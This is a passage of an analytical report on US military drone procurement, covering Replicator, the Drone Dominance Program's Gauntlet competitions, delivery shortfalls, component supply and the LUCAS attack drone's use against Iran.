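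Some of the choices were also poor or premature. Kumar said the team took chances on new designs, and some did not do everything they needed to within two years. Allen conceded that they "probably didn't select the perfect systems". He described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones a year earlier and now counted Replicator's among his most lethal weapons. Allen said the commander's staff then spent about an hour listing things to fix. A more basic problem was that most of the drones had a short range and would struggle to reach the fighting in a Pacific war. As of late 2024 the military was still deciding where to base them, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, suggested ships.

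Kumar thinks software is the hardest part. After the announcement, she said, "we all went to hardware", but thousands of drones are little use to a commander who cannot direct them together. Drones from different companies often cannot exchange data or divide up targets. The team spent about six months just collecting test data from across the military for developers to use. Kumar thinks coordinating drones becomes much harder above about 30.

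Software problems probably explain less of the shortfall than Kumar's emphasis might suggest. A drone that cannot cooperate with others still counts as delivered, so the total would have been low even with perfect software. The software problems mattered more for what troops could do with the drones they received. But software did compete with drones for money. In the second group, Hicks funded the software centrally while asking the services to pay for most of the additional drones themselves.

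### Did it change how the Pentagon buys?

Hicks and Sherman argue that Replicator was "never just about buying drones". They say the Pentagon considered more than 500 companies and gave contracts to over 30, three-quarters of which were not traditional defence contractors. Allen thinks the most important effect will be on the Navy, which used Replicator to find new makers of uncrewed boats. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the idea, told Air Force Times that Replicator showed the slow pace of buying was "a solvable problem".

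This argument has some merit. The Trump administration discarded many of its predecessor's projects but expanded drone buying, and Congress provided far more money for it. New companies are also central to the Drone Dominance Program. But Ukraine was showing the value of cheap drones every day, and President Trump ordered a push on drones in June 2025. The Pentagon would probably have started buying many more drones even without Replicator.

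Hicks intended the process to be repeatable. In September 2024 her boss, Lloyd Austin, announced a second round, Replicator 2, to buy defences against small drones. Its first purchase came in January 2026, more than 15 months later, whereas the first Replicator had delivered drones within about nine months. Hegseth had meanwhile moved the work to a new task force, so the change of administration may account for some of the delay.

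Hegseth also rejected Hicks's decision to leave the contracts with the services. She had left them there because she believed that earlier centralised efforts had worked for a while but changed little in the services' own offices. Hegseth has concentrated authority in a portfolio manager and wants a new command. Travis Metz, who manages the Drone Dominance Program, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that the program publishes its quantities and prices in advance and promises to buy from companies whose drones perform well. Replicator's suppliers had far less public information. Replicator deserves some credit for making the services more willing to buy from new companies, but there is little evidence that it changed the system as a whole.

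### The DAWG takes over

Replicator had depended on Hicks's personal attention. It had no permanent office, and most of its money was in other organisations' budgets. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) says that it was "limping along" by 2025 for these reasons, and that critics in Congress complained of stalled progress.

At the end of the two years, the Pentagon moved the work to the DAWG, then a new division of SOCOM. Defense One writes that the Pentagon "officially dissolved" Replicator, but when asked about it in December 2025, Paparo answered, "It's alive." The accounts are compatible because the Pentagon dropped the name and the arrangement but kept much of the work.

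The DAWG received a narrower list of weapons, limited to the larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. This partly addresses Replicator's range problem, because larger drones can carry enough fuel to cross the distances in the Pacific.

Hicks's team mostly tried to get other offices to move faster, while the DAWG has its own money and buying powers from Congress. Its director, Major General Steven Marks, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that its engineers work alongside the troops who use the equipment. He said its job is to match what commanders need with what engineers can develop and factories can build. He cited Russia's Rubicon, a drone organisation with its own command structure, as evidence that how a military organises its drone forces matters as much as the technology.

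Marks gave no number of drones or delivery date in his opening statement. Hicks had given both for Replicator, so people could see that it was late.

### A base rate from one case

If "hundreds" means 200 to 1,000 and the plan was for 2,500 to 3,000, the Pentagon had received between 7% and 40% of the planned systems shortly before the deadline. The best single guess is about a fifth. At the same rates, the Army would receive roughly 23,000 to 136,000 of its planned 340,000 or so small drones on time over two years.

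Those numbers deserve little weight. The count of deliveries comes mostly from one person, who gave no exact figure. The ratio also reflects late deliveries more than failure, because thousands of drones were on order and many have probably arrived since. A single case cannot show how much results vary. Gates's success with mine-resistant trucks would suggest a better outcome, although a war and an almost unlimited budget helped him.

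The new purchases also differ from Replicator in ways that make them easier in some respects and harder in others. Small attack drones are much simpler and cheaper than a Switchblade 600, and Congress provided the money for the first large orders in advance. But the quantities are about a hundred times larger. Kumar said Replicator's numbers were too small to really test American supply chains for batteries and other critical parts, and that an order for hundreds of thousands of drones would test them.

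## The Drone Dominance Program: buying small attack drones by competition

The Drone Dominance Program is placing orders of roughly the size Kumar had in mind. Its $1.1 billion comes from a 2025 law that Congress passed through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority outside the yearly defence budget. By late August 2026 companies had delivered 13,440 small attack drones, at least 2,000 of which had not yet been inspected. The programme's manager expects to have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027.

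### A fixed price and a published quantity

The Pentagon planned four phases over two years, each built around a competition called a Gauntlet (Lopez, 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). In the first phase, 12 companies would make 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. In the last, five companies would make 150,000 at $2,300 each. The programme, which plans for about 340,000 drones in total, belongs to Hegseth's office, although Oliverio credited it to the Army, whose website carried the announcement. The DIU runs it with the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, and the drones go to Marines and special operations units as well as the Army.

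Because the Pentagon published these prices and quantities in advance, companies compete on how well their drones perform. Knowing the quantities should also help young companies survive. Many build a good prototype but run out of money during the years they wait for a large order, which the industry calls the valley of death. A company that knows the Pentagon will buy tens of thousands of drones in September can show investors what a win would be worth.

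One drawback of fixing the price is that a company could sell a drone for $5,000 that costs $7,000 to build, as long as its investors covered the loss in the hope of bigger orders later. The price would then depend more on venture capital than on efficient production, and it might not last.

Larger orders for fewer companies should lower the cost of each drone, because a factory spreads its tooling and engineering costs over more units. Depending on fewer companies also makes the supply more fragile, as Replicator's reliance on one manufacturer showed. The programme limits this risk by opening each phase to newcomers and to companies that lost an earlier Gauntlet. In their written testimony to the Senate, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026) expected three to five winners in the final phase.

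### Why the targets changed

Officials have given several different totals and final prices. The table draws on the December announcement, the written testimony, the March 5 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the War Department's June 2026 *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

| Date | Total drones | Price in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, announcement | About 340,000 over two years | $2,300 |
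| February 2026, written testimony | Over 200,000 by January 2028 | Lower than in phase one, no figure |
| March 2026, Senate hearing | 300,000 "by next year" (Senator Roger Wicker) | Under $2,000 (Travis Metz) |
| June 2026, War Department | Over 200,000 by 2027 | About $3,000 |

The higher total stayed in use after officials had begun giving a lower one. Officials were already writing "over 200,000" in February, but three weeks later Wicker, the committee's chairman, spoke of 300,000. In March, DefenseScoop's *DOD placing first Drone Dominance orders this week* also gave the goal as more than 300,000.

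The War Department did not explain the changes when it published the June figures. The most likely reason for the higher price is the switch to American parts, which cost more. Metz told the senators that he did not expect American companies to match Chinese prices, partly because of wages.

The higher final price alone cannot account for the lower total. Paying $3,000 instead of $2,300 for 150,000 drones adds $105 million, about a tenth of the budget. A slower fall in price across the phases would matter more. Suppose the Pentagon pays $5,000 each for 60,000 drones in phase two, $4,000 each for 100,000 in phase three and $3,000 each after that. The $1.1 billion would then buy only about 270,000 drones in total, even if none of it went on tests, control stations or warheads.

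"Over 200,000" therefore looks more like a cautious minimum than a new plan. Metz told Reuters in July that the programme would have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027 (*Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, 2026). That fits 30,000 in phase one, 60,000 in phase two and about 100,000 in phase three. A full final phase of 150,000 would bring the total back to roughly 340,000. The original plan may still be possible in theory, but officials have stopped promising it, and there probably will not be enough money for it.

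### The first Gauntlet

The first Gauntlet ran for 14 days at Fort Benning, Georgia, ending in early March 2026. The Pentagon invited 25 companies. About 100 soldiers, Marines and special operations troops helped design the missions and then flew the drones. They were experienced pilots but had only two hours of training on each model, which was a rough test of whether ordinary troops could learn to use it.

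In one mission, the pilot had to fly a drone 10 kilometres over forest and hit a target. Trees and hills weaken radio signals, so this was hard even without an enemy jammer. To deal with this, some companies' drones trailed an optical fibre, and others had software that recognised the target over the last 100 metres. The troops scored each drone on its missions and then, separately, on whether they would take it to war.

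DroneXL (2026) reported that Skycutter came first with 99.3 points, Neros second with 87.5 and Napatree Technology third with 80.3. Eleven companies qualified for orders, and the bottom seven finished within three points of one another. Kratos SRE and Teal Drones, the only publicly traded competitors, did not qualify.

Skycutter's winning drone could be controlled through an optical fibre, which must have helped in the forest. The British company developed it with SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer that makes about 123,000 drones a month, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The winner was a version of a drone that had already been used in war for years. Senators had worried that the Pentagon was ignoring Ukrainian experience, but Metz could point out that he had invited some of Ukraine's best companies.

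Owen West, then Hegseth's senior adviser on the programme, told the same hearing that American companies had outperformed expectations. Those expectations look modest, because only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres, according to a later DIU post that Harper (2026) quotes in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

The DIU did not say whether the 24% referred to flights or models. Six out of 25 is exactly 24%, so it may have meant that six companies' drones could cover the distance. If so, at least five of the 11 winners had drones that never reached 10 kilometres. If it was counting flights, the Pentagon would spend about $21,000 on $5,000 drones for each one that got that far, whether or not it hit anything. Buying from these companies still made some sense, because the first order was partly meant to get factories running.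 But the first 30,000 drones are probably much less capable than those that won later.

### The second Gauntlet

The second competition was much larger. In June, 49 companies brought 79 different drones to a qualifying round at Camp Grayling, Michigan. Nineteen companies went on to the Gauntlet at Fort Carson, Colorado, where troops flew 23 models 1,858 times. Each company had to bring 120 drones.

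There were two types of mission. In "deep strike", pilots attacked distant targets, and in "close quarters battle" they flew in confined spaces such as buildings. The winners were:

- **Deep strike:** Perennial Autonomy, Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies, in that order.
- **Close quarters battle:** Neros, ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI, in that order.

The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from these nine companies. According to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026), it ordered 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, together more than a third of the planned total.

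Metz had told the senators in March that in this Gauntlet the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, would block satellite navigation and radio links and try to knock down every drone. The winners' statements are consistent with that. Perennial said troops flew its drone by day and night "under heavily contested conditions". Neros said its Archer AI drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the link.

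Those statements are advertising, however, and the DIU's public summary was about range. All 11 models it tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. The share of drones that the task force stopped would be more useful for judging these weapons.

Range did improve, but comparing the result with the earlier 24% exaggerates the gain. The qualifying round had already removed most of the weaker drones. Fort Carson is also more open than the Georgia forest, which helps radio signals, although its thin mountain air makes propellers less efficient. A model may also have "made it to 15 km" on its best flight rather than on most of them.

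Officials also said that the winning drones were cheaper than those in the first Gauntlet, but Neros's orders cast doubt on that. Terrill writes that the competitions have earned the company roughly $100 million in orders. Even if this covers all 18,400 or so drones that the programme is known to have ordered from Neros, it comes to about $5,400 each. The sum may include control stations, spare parts or training, in which case the drones themselves could still be cheaper. But the Pentagon would still be paying about $5,400 for each drone that troops can use, well above $3,000.

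### What the tests cannot show

The Gauntlets cannot reproduce an enemy that keeps adapting. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the hearing that Ukrainian manufacturers said they redesigned their drones every two weeks, whereas the Gauntlets are six months apart. Metz replied that the six months apply to the physical drone and that companies can update the software weekly or nightly. This answers part of the objection, since better software can help a drone recognise a camouflaged vehicle but cannot replace a radio that works on the wrong frequencies.

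Metz praised the companies' ability to modify their systems on the spot at Fort Benning, and said this had helped soldiers hit the targets. An infantry platoon will not usually have the manufacturer's engineers nearby to do this. A company can also check 120 competition drones by hand, but not 14,000 from a new production line. The Gauntlets are therefore better evidence of how good a design is than of how well the mass-produced drones will work for troops.

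Chance affects the rankings too. The 1,858 flights in the second Gauntlet average about 81 per model. If a drone succeeds half the time, 81 flights measure its success rate to within about 11 percentage points, and less precisely for each separate mission. The Gauntlet scores are not simple success rates, but a three-point spread across seven companies is probably too small to mean much. Neros's lead over most of the field in the first Gauntlet is better evidence of a real difference, especially since it did well again in the second.

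Rankings also depended on the mission. Skycutter had a nearly perfect score in Georgia, then came fourth in deep strike and missed the leaderboard for close quarters. Ukrainian Defense Drones, sixth in the first Gauntlet, made neither leaderboard in the second. The competitors and the rules on parts had also changed, so it is hard to say how much the missions mattered.

The Gauntlets are still a clear improvement on choosing a drone from a company's brochure or its own tests. They are good at rejecting drones that troops cannot fly. But they do not measure the chance that a drone from an ordinary batch, flown by a tired pilot against a defender who has seen that model before, destroys its target. That probability is needed to calculate the cost per target destroyed.

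### How many drones have arrived

Companies in the first phase had to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The final deliveries were therefore due by late July. By mid-June, when half the drones should already have arrived, the military had accepted a first batch and companies had shipped nearly 2,000 more (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*).

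Roblin's count of August 25, which comes from the programme's own tracking website, is the latest detailed one.

| Date | Ordered | Shipped or delivered | Accepted after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | Pentagon about to order 30,000 | None | None |
| June 18, 2026 | 30,000, according to Metz | Nearly 2,000, plus the first batch | First batch, size not given |
| August 25, 2026 | 22,320, according to the tracker | 13,440 | Fewer than 13,440 |
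| September 18, 2026 | About 60,000 more planned | No new count | No new count |
| October 1, 2026 | At least 22,000 of those 60,000 | No new count | No new count |
| February 2027 (forecast) | Just under 200,000 in total | No forecast | No forecast |

The companies had therefore delivered 60% of the drones on the tracker, or 45% of the 30,000 that officials said they had ordered. The tracker lists 7,680 fewer drones than officials did, and the difference may be a reserve for bonuses. The programme offered extra orders to companies that finished early. The first awards were also only 1,500 to 3,000 drones each, so 11 companies would have struggled to reach 30,000 without extra orders. If the difference is a reserve, "ordered" in June meant that the Pentagon had set the money aside, not that every drone was under contract.

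Only three of the 11 companies had delivered their full orders. Neros finished its 2,400 drones in early July and received a bonus order for 2,000 more. Griffon Aerospace delivered 1,920 and Ukrainian Defense Drones delivered 2,000, but all of Ukrainian Defense Drones' deliveries were still waiting for inspection, as were those from Skycutter and ModalAI. Inspectors may have found a problem with the parts, or may just have had a backlog.

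Perennial had delivered none. It may have started late, because it replaced Napatree on the list after the competition. It has also supplied many drones to American units under other contracts. Still, a few weeks later the Pentagon gave Perennial the second-largest known order of phase two, which suggests that test results counted for more than delivery records.

Deliveries did speed up over the summer. Companies delivered roughly 11,000 drones between mid-June and late August, or about 5,000 a month. At that rate, the next 60,000 would take a year. To deliver them within five months, companies would need to average 12,000 a month.

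In November, the Pentagon announced that the DRPM UxS had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East during 2026. More than 24,000 were defences against drones, and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The Pentagon described the attack drones as "deep-strike" weapons, so many were probably long-range models from outside this programme. Adding all 25,000 systems to the Drone Dominance total would therefore greatly overstate how many attack drones the military has.

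### Compared with "hundreds of thousands this year"

If Hegseth meant drones delivered in calendar 2026, the programme will fall far short of his figure. Even if every drone from the first two phases arrived by December 31, the programme would have about 90,000.

The total for fiscal 2027 depends on whether one counts orders or deliveries. Orders should reach just under 200,000 by February, or somewhat later, since Terrill reports that the third Gauntlet will begin in the spring. The final Gauntlet is due in the fall of 2027, so its 150,000 or so drones will probably fall into fiscal 2028. In the best case, companies would deliver about 170,000 drones by the end of September 2027, made up of the rest of phase one and all of phases two and three. If phase three goes like phase one, with 60% delivered after five months, deliveries would be closer to 130,000.

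Hegseth's figure is thus roughly right for drones on order, if one rounds up and adds the services' own purchases, but it looks too high for drones that troops already have. Metz thinks Ukraine makes about 500,000 small attack drones a month, so the programme's orders up to February equal about 12 days of Ukrainian production.

Metz told the senators that he expected troops to use up the great majority of these drones in training within months, which would leave few for a reserve. He said proper training would consume hundreds of thousands a year. On that estimate, the whole programme might cover a year or so of training.

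Future totals may also be harder to interpret. The programme was due to start "Gauntlet 2.5" in October for bomber drones, which drop munitions and can usually fly back. If officials include these in the total, it will no longer cover only one-way attack drones.

### Why deliveries slipped

Roblin blames a shortage of parts that the US military can legally buy, including motors, batteries, sensors, computer chips, navigation systems and speed controllers, which regulate the power to each motor. Ukraine and Russia mostly buy these parts from China, where they are cheap and plentiful.

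China's lead in consumer drones also gave it the parts industry, and Wicker said American drones now cost five to 25 times as much as Chinese ones. A factory that supplies millions of consumer drones can make a motor for a few dollars, while an American company with orders for a few thousand has to charge much more. West said the Pentagon used to pay $30,000 or $40,000 for the kind of small drone that its adversaries buy for about $500.

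Congress has banned the military from buying drones with any of about seven kinds of Chinese parts. The ban covers electronics that might leak data or let someone else take control, such as flight controllers, radios and cameras. It left out motors and batteries, which manufacturers continued to buy from China.

This complicates Roblin's explanation. In his July interview, Metz conceded that the "vast majority" of phase-one drones probably had Chinese motors, according to *Пентагон визнав* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters story. If most companies could still use Chinese motors, a lack of American ones was probably not the main reason that phase one ran late. More likely causes seem to be shortages of the electronics that Congress had already restricted, the inspection queue and the usual difficulties of starting a production line. Some companies may also have been changing suppliers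 early to prepare for the next Gauntlet.

In phase two, motors and batteries could become the main problem, because the programme no longer accepts Chinese ones. A quadcopter needs four motors, so 60,000 drones need 240,000 motors, and the original plan for 340,000 drones would need nearly 1.4 million. Shaheen said that only one American company made drone propulsion motors, ePropelled, which is in her state of New Hampshire. Another senator asked whether ePropelled could make them at scale, and Metz answered that it could not yet, but would.

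West thinks the gloomier accounts leave too much out. In May he objected that a *Wall Street Journal* article on Chinese parts left out "dozens of U.S. companies" that had begun making components. War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) partly supports him. The magazine counted 17 American companies that make flight controllers and their software, for example. But several of its counts rely on companies' own statements that they comply with the law, and a list of companies does not show how many parts they can make. Ten companies that each build 500 motors a month would need four years to equip 60,000 four-motor drones.

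Experience with flight controllers suggests that a ban can work. The Pentagon stopped buying drones with Chinese controllers in 2020, and American companies supplied replacements. But they had several years to do so, and the military was buying far fewer drones. The companies in this programme had about five months between the first orders and the ban on Chinese motors and batteries.

Drone motors also need permanent magnets for their copper coils to push against, and the strongest common type contains neodymium, a rare earth metal. China makes about 90% of these magnets. A company that assembles motors in New Hampshire may still have to stop work if Beijing restricts exports, as it did with several rare earths in 2025. Battery makers have a similar problem because China produces most of the world's lithium-ion cells and refines much of the material inside them.

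The Pentagon tightened its rules again on July 23 and made a fully domestic supply chain the final goal. In March, West had said the drones would be "American or allied" by late 2027. The difference matters because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan already make good batteries, motors and electronics. Letting companies use allied parts would probably remove much of the shortage without any dependence on China. Requiring American parts would make supplies safer in a long war, but it would also mean fewer and more expensive drones in the next few years.

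Checking where parts come from also takes time. West said inspectors have to review the list of materials, find out who owns the company, and take drones apart. Civilian demand may add to the shortage. US regulators effectively barred the leading Chinese drone makers from the American market in December 2025, so companies that build drones for farmers and surveyors now need many of the same parts.

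### Warheads

The drones may arrive without warheads. The DIU treats the warhead as a separate product that should fit many different drones, and it held the Lethality Prize Challenge to find suitable designs. Officials reviewed entries from 17 companies and picked five winners: Bravo Ordnance, Kela Technologies, Kraken Kinetics, Mountain Horse Solutions and Northrop Grumman (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*). The prize was only $10,000, but the programme recommends the winning designs to its drone makers.

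The judges also looked at how each warhead worked with the electronic safety device that prevents it from exploding until the drone is in flight. This device is one reason warheads are harder to supply than frames or propellers, because a fault in it can kill the crew rather than just lose the drone.

Northrop Grumman has made munitions for decades and says its design is ready for use. Most of the others are young companies. Bravo Ordnance, for instance, started in 2025 with $3.5 million and says it can create a custom warhead in two weeks or less. Making tens of thousands of warheads, however, requires explosives, licensed factories and safe storage. The number of combat-ready drones could therefore be well below the number delivered. This matters less for now, since troops can do most of their training without live explosives.

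### Orders, loans and Senator Reed's question

Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, asked in March whether the Pentagon was building real industrial capacity or "creating demand that will outstrip supply". Neither West nor Metz answered him directly.

Their other remarks suggest they expected demand to exceed supply at first and saw some benefit in that. West said the order would "stress our domestic supply chain" and so show where the shortages were. Two Pentagon offices, the Office of Strategic Capital and a division that supports the defence industrial base, would then lend to the companies that could fix them.

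Lending after the shortages appear means the government does not have to guess which part will run short. But a factory takes a year or more to build and equip, while the programme places a larger order every six months. A loan that a motor company receives in late 2026 may add few motors in time for drones due in early 2027.

In August the Pentagon gave conditional backing to an $820 million expansion of component production by Performance Drone Works, one of Replicator's suppliers, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. That sum is about three-quarters of the Drone Dominance Program's budget. Through an effort called SkyFoundry, the Army is also turning depots and arsenals that used to make tank parts and artillery shells into drone factories, as Judson (2025) describes in *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part*. By October 2026 the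 Army had opened depots to the production of drone parts, Aviation Week reports in *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand* (2026).

Foreign companies are bringing some capacity. The Pentagon invited six Ukrainian companies to the second Gauntlet, and all of them had formed joint ventures with American manufacturers or were about to, which was a condition for future orders. The Ukrainian companies know how to build drones by the hundred thousand, though much of their experience is with Chinese parts.

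In the short run, the answer to Reed's question is yes, because demand exceeded supply in the first phase, when the order was for 30,000 drones or fewer. Neros's early delivery shows that at least one company can keep up. In the long run, much depends on who buys drones after the last Gauntlet. An investor in a motor factory needs customers for perhaps ten years, but the programme has money for about two. The Pentagon plans for prices to be low enough by then for the services to buy drones from their regular budgets. Wicker told the hearing that steady demand "must be continued for quite a few years". If the services cut back after 2027, the new factories could have more capacity than orders.

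## LUCAS: the long-range attack drone used against Iran

The Drone Dominance Program buys drones that fly 10 or 20 kilometres. To attack targets hundreds of kilometres away, the US military has the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which it first fired at Iran on February 28, 2026. Officials have praised the drone highly but released very little evidence of how well it worked. In the first weeks of the war, the Pentagon's chief technology officer put its stock of LUCAS drones "in the dozens".

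### From practice target to weapon

LUCAS began as a practice target for American air-defence crews. According to Sandboxx, the Arizona company SpektreWorks copied Iran's Shahed-136 to make the target realistic, then turned the copy into a weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military command for the Middle East, told reporters that the United States had captured a Shahed, "pulled the guts out" and sent it home to be remade (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As “Indispensable” By U.S. Admiral*).

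SpektreWorks has not published detailed specifications for LUCAS. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* suggests LUCAS is probably the company's FLM 136 target drone with a warhead, so some published figures may describe the target drone instead. Sandboxx's *America’s LUCAS kamikaze drones will get a lot scarier* gives a length of 10 feet (3 metres), a payload of 40 pounds (18 kilograms) and a range of about 500 miles (800 kilometres). Army Recognition gives the same payload, a flight time of up to six hours and a range of more than 350 nautical miles (about 650 kilometres).

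TWZ's *U.S. Needs To Be Building Tens Of Thousands Of Shahed-136 Clones* puts the original Shahed's range at roughly 1,000 miles and its warhead at 50 to 100 pounds, so LUCAS flies about half as far with a lighter warhead. A LUCAS crew in the southern Gulf could easily reach the port of Bandar Abbas, but would have to launch from much farther north to attack Tehran, which is about 1,200 kilometres from Dubai.

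CENTCOM says each drone costs about $35,000, while DefenseScoop has reported prices of up to $55,000. The difference may reflect equipment, since crews can fit the drone with various payloads and radios. They can launch it by catapult, rocket booster or vehicle, according to Janes. In December 2025 sailors also launched one from the USS *Santa Barbara*, a small warship in the Gulf, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea*. A ship can move closer to the target, and the United States does not need another government's permission to attack from it.

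The Pentagon's research and engineering office took about a year to develop and test the drone. On December 3, 2025, CENTCOM announced that Task Force Scorpion Strike, a special operations unit, had formed a LUCAS squadron in the Middle East. According to a CENTCOM statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post, this came four months after Hegseth ordered the military to speed up its purchases of cheap drones. The squadron may have arrived before the weapon was finished. According to a U.S. Army article published the same day about tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, the final warhead was still to come. CENTCOM had less than three months to complete any remaining work before the war.

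### Satellite links and swarms

Unlike a basic Shahed, some LUCAS drones carry a satellite terminal, so an operator far away can redirect them in flight. *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* (Newdick, 2026) explains that a few drones with terminals could relay messages for a whole group, as long as the others stay within radio range.

The terminals use SpaceX's satellites. After the bombing began, SpaceX told the Pentagon it should be paying about $25,000 per terminal instead of $5,000, and the Pentagon eventually agreed, according to a Reuters investigation that Quartz (2026) summarises. SpaceX argued that the drones were using a service meant for aircraft. Defence officials replied that the fee covers a month of use for an aircraft, whereas an attack drone needs the link for a few hours at most, as Babel recounts. The Pentagon disputes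 the story, according to TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence*.

If Reuters is right, a connected LUCAS costs about $60,000 instead of $35,000. If the drones relayed the connection so that only one in five needed a terminal, the fee would add an average of $5,000 per drone.

Officials have said since LUCAS first deployed that it can swarm. In a swarm, drones exchange information and divide up the work, for example by sending a second drone to a target when the first is shot down. Firing 20 drones at once without this coordination is only a salvo. The Pentagon did not choose the company Shield AI to add swarming software, called Hivemind, until May 2026, after the first round of fighting. Shield AI planned flight tests from July and a demonstration in the fall, in which one operator would direct a group of LUCAS drones. The drones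 that CENTCOM fired in February, March and April did not have Hivemind. They may have used some simpler form of coordination, but CENTCOM has not described any.

### What LUCAS did in the war

CENTCOM confirmed on the first day of the war that it had used LUCAS. Senator Wicker called this America's first use of one-way attack drones in combat, but American troops had used the small Switchblade in Afghanistan more than a decade earlier, so his claim is true only of long-range drones. Some open-source researchers think US forces also fired LUCAS drones at Venezuela in January 2026, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this.

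The opening strikes on Iran hit Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields, according to Defense News (2026), but that list covers the whole operation, including strikes by bombers and fighter jets. Cooper answered "Good ones" when Altman asked him on March 5 what kinds of targets LUCAS had attacked.

Officials were just as vague about quantity, and their statements conflict:

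- Cooper said in a video message in early March that his forces had fired "countless" one-way attack drones.
- Senator Reed told the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 5 that American forces, fighting alongside Israel, had used hundreds.
- Emil Michael, the chief technology officer, said that LUCAS was not in full-rate production and that the Pentagon "shipped what we had", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*.
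- Captain Tim Hawkins, CENTCOM's spokesman, would not tell DefenseScoop how many drones the command had fired or how many it had left.

Michael's estimate is the most credible. His office developed LUCAS, so he was in a position to know, and he had no obvious reason to understate the number. A *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Militarnyi's *US Plans to Mass-Produce LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Used in Strikes on Iran* also says that SpektreWorks had built dozens. Reed's figure may include Israeli drones or smaller American ones. But Michael may have meant the drones still in stock, in which case the task force could have fired more than he suggests.

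LUCAS accounted for a small share of the targets struck. CENTCOM's forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, according to its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). If the task force fired 100 drones in that time and each destroyed a different target, LUCAS accounted for less than 2% of them. With 500 drones and the same perfect record, it would have accounted for about 8%.

CENTCOM used LUCAS again on the night of April 6, a day before President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire. Cooper said then that "hundreds of U.S. drones" were taking part in the war, a count that included every kind of uncrewed system, such as boats, underwater vehicles and ground robots, not just attack drones (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026)). Fighting resumed in the summer, and on July 12 CENTCOM attacked Iran with one-way aerial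 drones and, for the first time, one-way sea drones (Egypt Independent's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026)).

There is some evidence that LUCAS drones have failed. Altman describes a video that is said to show one lying largely intact in Iraq, with its satellite terminal hanging from a cable. If the video is genuine, that drone neither reached Iran nor exploded, and Iran or its allies may have been able to study it. Iran's army said it shot down another over Bandar Abbas on October 25. Iranian state media published a photograph of the wreckage and claimed an earlier shootdown in July. CENTCOM had not confirmed the October loss when DeCamp (2026) wrote *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*. A few losses would be normal for a weapon of this kind, and the success rate can't be estimated from them without the number of launches.

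Cooper, who was running the war, called LUCAS "indispensable", and Michael, whose office had developed it, said that the drones "work very well so far". Both therefore had reasons to be positive, and neither said how many drones hit their targets. Outside writers have been more cautious. Army Recognition argues that the important question is whether LUCAS can provide "enough reliable effects per dollar", and that its survival will depend on things like its route, its resistance to jamming and how many drones attack together.

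Even a high success rate in Iran would be hard to apply elsewhere. Stealth bombers, fighters and electronic-warfare jets were attacking Iran's air defences at the same time, which must have made it easier for slow, propeller-driven drones to reach their targets. The drones may also have helped the aircraft, if Iranian crews switched on their radars or fired missiles to stop them. A drone that draws such a response is useful even if it never reaches its target, but a count of hits would not include it.

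### What $782 million bought

The stock of attack drones had grown by the fall. In 2026 the DRPM UxS delivered about 25,000 systems to CENTCOM, at a cost of about $782 million. Nearly all were defences against drones, but about 1,300 were one-way attack drones. The War Department's November 4 release, published by Seapower Magazine as *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), also lists more than 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. Owen West heads both the DRPM UxS and Project Agincourt, according to the release.

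The department did not say which attack drones it had delivered or how much it spent on each type. If all 1,300 were LUCAS, they would have cost about $46 million (6% of the $782 million total) at $35,000 each, or about $72 million (9%) at $55,000 each. Dividing the total by the number of systems gives an average of about $31,000, which is close to the price of a LUCAS only by coincidence. The average mixes boats with small counter-drone devices, so it should not be used as the price of any one type of system.

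The increase from dozens of drones to as many as 1,300 is substantial. If nearly all of them arrived after mid-March, CENTCOM received about 170 a month, while Russia makes thousands of its own version of the Shahed every month. The 1,300 drones, some of which CENTCOM has already fired, are less than 1% of the "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems that Hegseth spoke of in October.

### LUCAS or a Tomahawk?

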